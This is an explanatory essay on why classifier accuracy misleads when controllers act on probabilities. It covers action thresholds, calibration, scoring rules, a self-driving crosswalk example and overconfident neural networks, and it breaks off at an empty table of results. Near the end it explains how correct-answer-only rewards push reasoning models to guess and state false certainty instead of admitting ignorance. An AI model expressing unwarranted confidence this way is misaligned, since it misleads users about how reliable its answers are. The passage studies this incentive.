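# Why a classifier's accuracy can mislead when a controller acts on its probabilities

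## What a classifier reports and what a controller does with it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or roadside objects into pedestrians and everything else. Most modern classifiers produce a probability for each class. In many automated systems, those probabilities go to a controller, the part of the system that chooses an action. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the right one. This is reasonable if the controller uses only the top class, but less reasonable if the controller also uses the probabilities, because accuracy depends only on which probability is largest.

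Ullah, Fan and Wongpiromsarn illustrate this with a self-driving car in *Design and Evaluation of Object Classifiers for Probabilistic Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. A pedestrian stands beside a crosswalk, and the classifier gives probability 0.51 to "not a pedestrian" and 0.49 to "pedestrian". A controller that stops only when "pedestrian" is the most likely class drives on, but one that uses the probabilities can stop, since a 0.49 chance of a pedestrian is ample reason to brake. Accuracy counts this case as one error, just as it would if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01.

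In symbols, a classifier with K classes maps an input x to a probability vector p = (p₁, …, p_K), whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A neural network typically gets there by computing a raw score z_k for each class and passing the scores through the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The predicted label ŷ is the class with the largest entry, and over n test cases with true classes y_i,

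$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i = y_i\}.$$

Softmax makes a classifier's outputs sum to 1, but they don't necessarily match how often events occur. Engineers treat these outputs as probabilities even though, as Ullah and colleagues point out, they are not probabilities in the strict sense.

### Four uses of the output

The simplest controller is label-based, meaning that it uses only the predicted label. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes a car approaching a sidewalk that may hold a pedestrian, a static object or nothing. The car has a separate driving routine for each case. If the perception module misclassifies a pedestrian as an object, the car runs the object routine and slows to a crawl without stopping.

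A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much a system can lose by acting on an object's current label. An Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then classified her variously as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped her tracking history, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human operator had been looking down. The published timeline lists labels without probabilities, so it doesn't show what a controller that used the probabilities would have done. Uber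 later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

A slightly more elaborate controller compares a probability with a fixed number. In the rule that Ullah and colleagues describe, the car stops if the probability of a pedestrian is at least some threshold, holds its speed if that probability is lower but the object may well move, and accelerates otherwise. If the first threshold is 0.3, the car stops for the pedestrian at 0.49. With two classes, taking the top label amounts to using a threshold of one half. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, hard-codes that value as its default. Its guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns that the default is wrong for most uses and gives an insurance example in which the best threshold is about 0.02. The right value, called the action threshold, follows from how bad each of the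 two kinds of error is. Small errors in the probability matter most near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, then 0.5999 and 0.6001 lead to different actions, but a reported 0.1 could be far off without changing the action.

Software products use similar rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. ChatGPT applies the teenage safeguards when the account may belong to a minor, and defaults to them when OpenAI is not confident about the user's age. An account whose most likely label is "adult" can therefore still get the safeguards.

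More generally, a controller can hold a table of costs C(k, a), the cost of taking action a when the true class is k, and choose the action with the least expected cost:

$$a^*(p) = \arg\min_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, C(k,a).$$

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call this the Bayes decision in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. The actions need not correspond to the classes. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) note in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that one action can be to abstain. In an example from Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1, and going without one in the rain costs 0.9. If the forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain, carrying has an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and going without has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The Bayes decision is therefore to carry the umbrella, even though the predicted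 label is "dry".

This kind of controller can depend on every entry of the vector, including the small ones. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues compare two outputs for the same image in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019). One gives 0.9 to "no creature", 0.1 to "person" and 0 to "animal"; the other gives 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Both outputs give the same predicted label with the same probability, but it might make sense for a car to respond differently to each, because people and animals behave differently near roads.

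The fourth use is to feed the probabilities into a running belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states of the world that the controller revises with each observation. *Semantic-level Decentralized Multi-Robot Decision-Making using Probabilistic Macro-Observations* (2017) motivates this with a robot watching an object through a sequence of images: taking the top class of each image separately can give labels that jump about, so the robot combines the probabilities over time. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, do the same for planning. Their controller first carries its old belief forward through a model of how the world changes, which gives a prediction $\tilde b(s)$ for each state s. It then multiplies by the classifier's probability for that state given the new image z, and rescales:

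$$b_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{f(s \mid z)\,\tilde b(s)}{\sum_{s'} f(s' \mid z)\,\tilde b(s')}.$$

Because the update multiplies probabilities, their errors compound. Suppose the controller starts at 50% that a stationary object is a pedestrian, and the classifier gives 0.8 for each of three independent images. The controller's belief rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.98. If the right figure for each image was 0.6, the belief should have reached only 0.77.

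Schäfers and colleagues tested their method in several simulated environments, including one where a car at an intersection had to read a traffic light and listen for an ambulance. With clean images, the classifier's probabilities helped a great deal. The car's average return was −3.57 (higher is better), compared with −3.32 for perfect perception and −15.4 when the camera was ignored. When the researchers added noise to the images, performance fell further at the intersection than in the other environments. They attribute this to overconfidence, because the traffic-light classifier often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on noisy images. Their safeguard discounts the classifier's output when it looks uncertain, so it could not catch these confident errors.

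### Calibrated and informative

All of the uses except the first need the probabilities to mean something. The standard meaning is frequency. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same probability vector q, each class k turns up in a share q_k of them:

$$P\big(Y = k \mid p(X) = q\big) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every reported } q.$$

For the car, this means that if the classifier gives 100 objects a 0.49 chance of being a pedestrian, about 49 of them are pedestrians. Many machine-learning papers use a weaker definition that covers only the top probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten inputs whose top probability is 0.7, where the predicted label should be right for seven. If it is right for four, the model is miscalibrated at that level.

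With three or more classes, a model can meet the weaker definition and still make errors that matter to a controller. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class model that passes both the top-probability check and a separate check of each class, but whose full probability vectors are wrong. When this model outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class never occurs in those cases, so a controller that takes expensive precautions against it takes them needlessly.

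Calibration is also different from informativeness. Suppose that 30% of the objects beside a crosswalk are pedestrians. One model always identifies the object correctly but gives its answer a probability of only 0.8. It is 100% accurate but badly underconfident, because the events it puts at 0.8 always happen. A second model gives every object a 0.3 probability of being a pedestrian. It is perfectly calibrated, and it is 70% accurate because it always predicts "not a pedestrian". However, it gives the controller no information about the particular object, so the controller must either stop for every object or stop for none.

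Replacing each 0.8 with 1 and each 0.2 with 0 repairs the first model. The second cannot be repaired, because it gives the same probability to every input, and adjusting that number cannot separate pedestrians from mailboxes. There are endlessly many calibrated classifiers between the second model and an ideal one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that grouping the inputs in any way and reporting each group's class frequencies produces a calibrated model. How useful that model is depends on how well the groups separate the classes.

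### Three scores for probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of miscalibration. One sorts the n test cases into M groups (bins) by the probability of the predicted label, and averages the gap between that probability and the observed accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc(B_m) is the share of correct labels in group m and conf(B_m) is the average top probability there. The result depends on how one draws the groups, among other weaknesses.

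The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability p_i of an event and the outcome y_i, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

(Some papers, including that of Ullah and colleagues, sum the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the figure when there are two.)

Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero:

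$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i).$$

Here are all three on three objects:

| Reported chance of a pedestrian | Truth | Label correct? | Squared difference | −ln(probability of the truth) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | pedestrian | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | mailbox | no | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 0.2 | mailbox | yes | 0.04 | 0.223 |

Accuracy is 2/3. The Brier score is 0.41 / 3 ≈ 0.137 and the log loss is 1.245 / 3 ≈ 0.415, with the middle object contributing most of both. ECE uses the top probabilities, which are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. With one group from 0.5 up to 0.75 and another from 0.75 to 1, the first group holds one case and has a gap of |0 − 0.6| = 0.6 between accuracy and average top probability. The second holds two cases and has a gap of |1 − 0.85| = 0.15. The ECE is therefore (1/3) × 0.6 + (2/3) × 0.15 = 0.3.

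The same scores on the two extreme models come out like this:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right, always at 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Always reports the base rate of 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the model whose predictions don't depend on the road. In this case, choosing by accuracy gives the better model. A milder version of this problem occurs in real data. Ullah and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' accuracies were 77% and 86%, a large difference, but their ECEs were almost identical at 0.048 and 0.046. The more accurate network also had the better Brier score, 0.20 compared with 0.37.

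Ferrer and Ramos conclude from cases like these that calibration measures should play no part in choosing between models. If one model has the lower ECE and the other has the lower error rate, those two measures don't determine which to deploy. They would compare models on the Brier score, log loss or another proper scoring rule (a score whose expected value is best when the reported probabilities are the true ones), and use calibration measures only to diagnose a model that someone intends to fix. This seems right for choosing between two models, but it still leaves some room for judgement because different scoring rules can rank the same models differently, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues note.

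### Why an expected-cost controller needs calibration

A controller that minimises expected cost treats the classifier's reported probabilities as the true ones. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, explains when this is safe, using a result from Zhao and colleagues. If the classifier is calibrated, this approach gives the best average result of any rule based only on the classifier's output.

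The proof is short. Take all the cases that receive the same vector q. The controller can't tell them apart, so it takes one action a in all of them, and its average cost there is

$$\sum_k P\big(Y=k \mid p(X)=q\big)\, C(k,a) = \sum_k q_k\, C(k,a).$$

The equality is the definition of calibration. The controller minimises the right-hand side, so its choice also minimises the actual average harm for that group. The same holds for every other group, and therefore overall. Without calibration, the two sides differ. If only 5 in 100 objects reported at 0.49 are pedestrians, the controller overestimates the expected harm of driving on about tenfold.

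Calibration has two practical benefits. The controller correctly estimates its own average cost, so an engineer can predict how the system will perform before deploying it. The guarantee also holds for every table of costs, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) emphasises, so a single calibrated rain forecast can serve both someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors.

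The guarantee covers averages, not individual cases, so it is weaker than it may sound. Simeone notes that acting through a predictor can lead to much worse decisions. With the base-rate model, the "best" rule is one fixed action for every object. Calibration is also not strictly necessary. Ferrer and Ramos argue that a miscalibrated model is good enough if it leads to good decisions, and the model that is always right at 0.8 is an example. It reports 0.8 for every pedestrian and 0.2 for everything else, so a controller that stops at any threshold between those two values never makes a mistake. With the threshold at 0.1, the same controller stops for every mailbox, exactly as it would with the base-rate model.

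## From the costs of errors to an action threshold, with two classifiers compared

To work out the action threshold for the car at the crosswalk, suppose that a needless stop costs 1 unit, mostly in delay, and that driving on when there is a pedestrian costs k units. Correct actions cost nothing.

| | Pedestrian | Not a pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 1 |
| Drive on | k | 0 |

If the probability of a pedestrian is p, stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p and driving on has an expected cost of kp. Stopping is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ kp, which rearranges to

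$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If a missed pedestrian is 9 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The controller should stop for the pedestrian whom the classifier put at 0.49 whenever k is more than about 1.04.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any four costs. Write c_FP for the cost of a needless stop, c_FN for a missed pedestrian, c_TP for a correct stop and c_TN for correctly driving on. Then

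$$t^* = \frac{c_{FP}-c_{TN}}{(c_{FP}-c_{TN})+(c_{FN}-c_{TP})}.$$

Only the ratio of the two differences matters, so the simple formula still works if k stands for that ratio. The zeros in the table are therefore harmless, even though a real car loses as much time stopping for a pedestrian as for a mailbox. If every stop costs 1 and every collision costs L, the threshold is 1/L, which is the same as setting k = L − 1.

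The zeros can still make cost totals wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank is left with the same money in both cases. The table still gives the right threshold (refuse if the chance of default is at least 1/6), but its totals are wrong for comparing different groups of customers. In Elkan's comparison of two groups of four, the table's costs differ by 6 when the true difference is 8. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses the same dataset as its worked example.

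Costs can also vary from case to case, and the threshold varies with them. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 0.02x if it isn't. Under the formula, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). This threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000, so the bank should refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate. A car's k would presumably rise similarly with its speed, so the controller would use the same classifier at many different thresholds.

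One can instead build the costs into training, so that the predicted label already reflects them. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative training examples by t*/(1 − t*) moves a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to t*. With k = 100, this means keeping one in every hundred non-pedestrian examples. However, Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards. This also makes it easy to change the costs later.

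Thresholds in safety work are often far below one half. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, against an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX published no costs, but by the formula, its threshold implies that a collision is about 3.3 million times as costly as a needless manoeuvre, and the industry standard implies a ratio of about 10,000. The satellites apply their rule autonomously, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The rule and some distance-based criteria led to about 207,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026. If the probabilities are roughly right, nearly all of these manoeuvres were needless, as they should be at such a low threshold.

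### More actions, more classes and limits on risk

Many controllers have a third option between carrying on and stopping. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out the equivalent problem for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Under their rule, the doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats if it is above an upper one, and tests if it is in between.

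For the car, the middle action could be to slow down. Let slowing cost s when the object isn't a pedestrian and m when it is. Setting the expected costs of neighbouring actions equal gives

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{s}{s+k-m}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{1-s}{1-s+m}.$$

With k = 100, s = 0.2 and m = 10, the car drives on when the probability is below 0.0022, slows when it is between 0.0022 and 0.074, and stops when it is higher. The car no longer changes action at the original threshold of 0.0099. Slowing is useful only if s + m/k is less than 1, where s is the share of stopping's delay that remains and m/k is the share of driving on's harm that remains. Otherwise the two thresholds meet or cross, and at every probability either driving on or stopping is at least as good as slowing.

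The same formulas apply to deferring to a human, which Simeone treats as another action with its own cost. If a remote operator costs 0.5 units per call and always gets the answer right, then s and m are both 0.5, and the car should call the operator when the probability is between 0.005 and 0.5. Each added action tends to create another threshold, near which a small error in the probability changes what the car does.

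With more than two classes, a separate threshold for each class is only an approximation. Suppose that an unnecessary stop costs 1, hitting an animal costs 20 and hitting a pedestrian costs 100, and that the classifier gives an object a 0.005 chance of being a pedestrian and a 0.03 chance of being an animal. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for driving on and 0.965 for stopping, so the car should stop. A controller with one threshold per class would drive on, because 0.005 is below the pedestrian threshold of 0.0099 and 0.03 is below the animal threshold of 1/21, or 0.048. Ullah and colleagues describe this design as widely used. They suggest taking the most conservative action when an object passes several thresholds, but that doesn't help when an object passes none.

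Other controllers assign no cost to harm. They choose the lowest-cost plan whose estimated probability of a collision stays within a fixed limit ε, a requirement called a chance constraint. At the crosswalk, the car may drive on only if p is at most ε, so ε acts as an action threshold. It matches the cost-based threshold when ε = 1/(1 + k). A limit of 0.05, which *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) uses for a simulated robot among pedestrians, corresponds to k = 19. Unlike the cost-based controller, a controller with this limit accepts any delay to reduce the risk from 0.051 to 0.049, but none to reduce it further. When the robot in that simulation has no plan within the limit, it slows to a stop.

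Simeone describes a related controller that guards against bad outcomes with a chosen probability 1 − α. It can use a set of classes that contains the true one with at least that probability, and prepare for the worst class in the set. For the car, the set must include "pedestrian" whenever p is above α, so α is the threshold here.

A limit on risk is a limit on *estimated* risk. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) is explicit that, when a prediction model supplies the probabilities, the guarantee relates to the model's estimate. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested what happens when the estimates are wrong. They sent a simulated robot down a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately distorted its uncertainty about its own position and about where people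 would walk. These are the results from their most crowded scene:

| Own position | Pedestrian predictions | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% | 47 s |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% | 57 s |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% | 47 s |

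With overconfident inputs, the robot was in collision (closer to a person than the combined size of the two allowed) about fifty times as often as it predicted. Underconfident pedestrian predictions made it slower but more successful. When it was also underconfident about its own position, the success rate fell to 67%. Serfling and colleagues explain that the two uncertainties together spread the probability so thinly that the estimated risk at any one place became small. Adding a safety margin to the uncertainty is therefore not reliably safe. They also note that in several earlier studies, collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed and robots were more cautious than necessary.

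### The threshold built into accuracy

Accuracy has a cost ratio built into it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make this precise using expected regret, the average extra cost per case compared with perfect decisions. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The best threshold for a calibrated model is then c itself, which is the same as 1/(1 + k). The expected regret is

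$$R = c \times (\text{share of false alarms}) + (1-c)\times(\text{share of misses}),$$

where both shares are out of all cases. If c = 1/2, every error costs one half, so R is half the error rate. Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, and therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R \quad \text{at } c = 1/2.$$

Ranking classifiers by accuracy thus ranks them by cost for a user who considers both errors equally bad and acts at 0.5. It doesn't measure how they perform at any other threshold. Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer screening to show how odd equal costs can be. A missed cancer may kill, while needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. In their cost model, using accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

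Accuracy is nevertheless very commonly reported. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among the papers with binary classifiers, accuracy was the most commonly reported measure at ICML (55.8%) and FAccT (61.3%). At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, log loss or similar scores.

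A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the papers for this survey. A stronger model then checked the papers with binary classifiers, and the researchers checked a handful by hand, so the percentages may be somewhat off. The survey also counts what papers report, which is weaker evidence of how engineers choose a classifier for a car or a hospital. Still, the broad pattern seems believable, and it suggests that someone choosing from published results will often find accuracy but no Brier score or log loss.

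### Classifiers A and B at the crosswalk

In an invented example, two classifiers each judge the same 10,000 objects beside crosswalks, of which 1,000 are pedestrians. A missed pedestrian costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, so the threshold is 0.0099.

| Classifier | Reported chance of a pedestrian | Objects | Pedestrians | Other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 900 | 880 | 20 |
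| A | 0.001 | 9,100 | 120 | 8,980 |
| B | 0.90 | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| B | 0.20 | 1,350 | 270 | 1,080 |
| B | 0.00127 | 7,850 | 10 | 7,840 |

A labels 880 pedestrians and 8,980 other objects correctly, so its accuracy is 98.6%. B labels every object at 0.20 as "not a pedestrian", which is wrong for 270 of them. It labels 720 + 1,080 + 7,840 = 9,640 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 96.4%. A makes 140 errors and B makes 360, so most people would choose A based on accuracy.

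Here is what each classifier costs with each kind of controller:

| Controller | Classifier | Needless stops | Missed pedestrians | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-based | A | 20 | 120 | 12,020 |
| Label-based | B | 80 | 280 | 28,080 |
| Probability-based | A | 20 | 120 | 12,020 |
| Probability-based | B | 1,160 | 10 | 2,160 |

With the label-based controller, A is less than half as expensive as B, and accuracy leads to the right choice. In fact A is cheaper for this controller at every value of k, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. (This isn't guaranteed. A classifier can be more accurate overall and still miss more pedestrians.)

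With the probability-based controller, the ranking reverses, and A costs more than five times as much as B. The controller acts the same with A as before, because 0.98 and 0.001 are on opposite sides of both thresholds, 0.5 and 0.0099. With B, it now stops for the 1,350 objects that B scores at 0.20. This adds 1,080 needless stops but avoids hitting 270 pedestrians, which lowers the total cost.

A's problem is in its larger group, where it assigns a 0.001 probability of being a pedestrian to 9,100 objects, although 120 of them (1.3%) are pedestrians. The controller drives on because the assigned probability is below the threshold, but it should stop because the true frequency is above it. A car that ignored the classifier and stopped for every object would incur a total cost of only 9,000, one for each needless stop. At this cost ratio, a classifier that is 98.6% accurate is worse than none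 for a controller that acts on its probabilities as reported.

Scoring the accuracy of the controller's *actions* would be even more misleading. The car acts correctly for 98.6% of objects with A and 88.3% (8,830 out of 10,000) with B. It makes more than eight times as many errors with B, but nearly all of them are the less serious kind.

AUC-ROC happens to be higher for the better classifier here (0.939 for A and 0.973 for B), but it isn't a reliable guide either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of B's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC-ROC at 0.973 but put every object below the threshold, so the car would never stop, at a cost of 100,000. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that high accuracy, a good AUC or a good Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions.

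### Changing the cost ratio

The reversal depends on k. The next table recalculates the cost for the probability-based controller, moving the threshold to 1/(1 + k) each time.

| k | Threshold | Cost with A | Cost with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 140 | 360 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1,220 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 2,420 | 1,360 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 12,020 | 2,160 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 60,020 | 6,160 |
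| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

At k = 1, each classifier's cost equals its number of wrong labels, as the identity between accuracy and regret requires. From k = 4, the controller stops for the objects that B scores at 0.20, so B costs 1,160 + 10k and A costs 20 + 120k. These are equal when 110k = 1,140, at a k of about 10.4. A has the lower cost from k = 1 up to that point, after which B does.

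B's advantage grows until k is close to 1,000 and then disappears. Once the threshold drops below 0.001, the controller stops for every object with either classifier, at a total cost of 9,000. With A, the total cost falls from about 120,000 to 9,000 at that point, even though the cost of each missed pedestrian has risen slightly. This drop is a sign that A's probabilities are wrong, because with calibrated probabilities the controller would already have been stopping for these objects.

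The crossover at 10.4 is specific to these invented numbers, and another pair of classifiers would have a different one or none. Still, it is low compared with the ratios in real safety decisions. Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer. The recommended treatment thresholds range from a 1.66% to a 3% risk of cancer, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59 and 32. The satellite thresholds correspond to ratios in the thousands and millions. At those ratios, the controller would stop for every object whether it used A or B, and a useful classifier would have to report much smaller probabilities accurately.

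### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that someone knows the costs. In practice people disagree about them, as the tamoxifen thresholds show, and few would want to put a number on hitting a pedestrian. But choosing between A and B doesn't require exact costs. B is the better choice for any k between 10.4 and 999, so an engineer who is sure that a missed pedestrian is between 20 and 500 times as bad as a needless stop doesn't need to settle on 100. An engineer whose estimates run from 5 to 20 does have to narrow them down, because B is the better choice for only part of that range. The controller still needs a particular threshold, but with B, every threshold between 0.00127 and 0.20 leads to the same actions.

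It also assumes that the decisions are independent, so that stopping for one object doesn't affect the cost of stopping for another. This assumption fails if there is a quota. Suppose that, instead of braking, the system sends the most suspicious objects to a remote operator who can review only 900 of the 10,000. The operator would see 880 pedestrians with A but only about 740 with B, whose top 900 are the 800 objects at 0.90 and 100 of those at 0.20. A is now the better classifier, and stays better until the operator can review about 1,650 objects. Under a quota, how well the classifier ranks the objects near the cut-off matters much more than the probabilities themselves. Independence also fails if the car takes several images of the same pedestrian, because a later image may correct an early miss. The cost of 100 should then apply to the whole encounter, not to each image.

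The last assumption is that pedestrians make up 10% of the objects in use, as they did in the test. If only this share changes, and pedestrians and other objects each look the same as before, Elkan shows how to update the probabilities. Convert each object's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), then multiply by the ratio of the new population odds of a pedestrian to the old. If the car moves to a street where half the objects are pedestrians, the population odds go from 1/9 to 1, so every object's odds rise ninefold. The probability for B's lowest group goes from 0.00127 to about 0.011, which is above the threshold, so the car should now stop for those objects too, but a controller that still uses 0.00127 will drive past them.

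## Why a more accurate model can report worse probabilities

Classifier A is more accurate than B at the crosswalk, yet the car does much worse when it acts on A's probabilities. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability in each case. The probabilities can change a lot without affecting accuracy, as long as the same class stays highest every time.

One such adjustment is to divide all of a network's raw scores by a positive number T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose that an object gets a score of 2.2 for "not a pedestrian" and 0 for "pedestrian". The probability of "not a pedestrian" is then $1/(1+e^{-2.2/T})$, and a car with a threshold of 0.0099 acts as follows:

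| Temperature | "Not a pedestrian" | "Pedestrian" | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Stop |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stop |
| 0.32 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Drive on |

Every row has the same predicted label and therefore the same accuracy. Which row is right depends on whether objects with these scores are pedestrians 40%, 10% or 0.1% of the time.

A has this kind of fault. If it reported the true frequency of 0.013 for its larger group instead of 0.001, its labels and accuracy would stay the same, but the car would stop for the whole group.

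The same thing happens in engineering. Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models*, fitted models that predict how parts of bridges deteriorate between inspections. They tried four ways of rescaling the inputs (age, length, area and traffic) on ten sets of bridge data. With the Box-Cox transformation, fitting converged on only four sets. On three of those four, log loss was 7 to 13 times as high as with the other methods, although accuracy was comparable. A selection rule based on accuracy and fitting speed still put the Box-Cox version among the best choices for three sets. The study calculates log loss with a floor of one in a trillion on each probability, so a single change that was assigned almost no probability can add up to 27.6 to the total. A few such cases could account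 for much of the gap, but they are also the cases that would most surprise someone who schedules repairs by these probabilities.

### Training past the right label

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising log loss, a proper scoring rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that minimising log loss would guarantee a calibrated model if the data were unlimited and the minimum were reached. With limited data, training can go past the point where the probabilities are right.

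Take a training example on which the correct class leads the other by a score of d. Its log loss is ln(1 + e^−d), which keeps falling as d grows. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can therefore reduce its training loss further just by scaling up all its scores, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. None of its labels change. On new cases, however, some of the labels are wrong, and the extra confidence is costly there. Here are the figures for a two-class network that is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new cases:

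| Probability given to the predicted label | Log loss in training | Log loss on new cases | Accuracy on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 90% |

Judged by the training loss, 0.999 is about a hundred times better than 0.9. On new cases it is more than twice as bad.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, drew wide attention to overconfidence in 2017. According to Minderer and colleagues, Guo's team found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and calibration could deteriorate even while the error rate fell.

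A later stage of training can also undo good calibration. Language models first learn to predict text, then go through post-training to make them useful as assistants. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report that the ECE of GPT-4's answer probabilities on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

### Rewarding only correct answers

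The separation between accuracy and calibration is clearest in reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore receives an average reward of p, whatever confidence the model expresses. As a result, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher average reward than an admission of ignorance, and claiming certainty does not lower the reward.

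In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested each model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering mathematics, science, trivia and common sense. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

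| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
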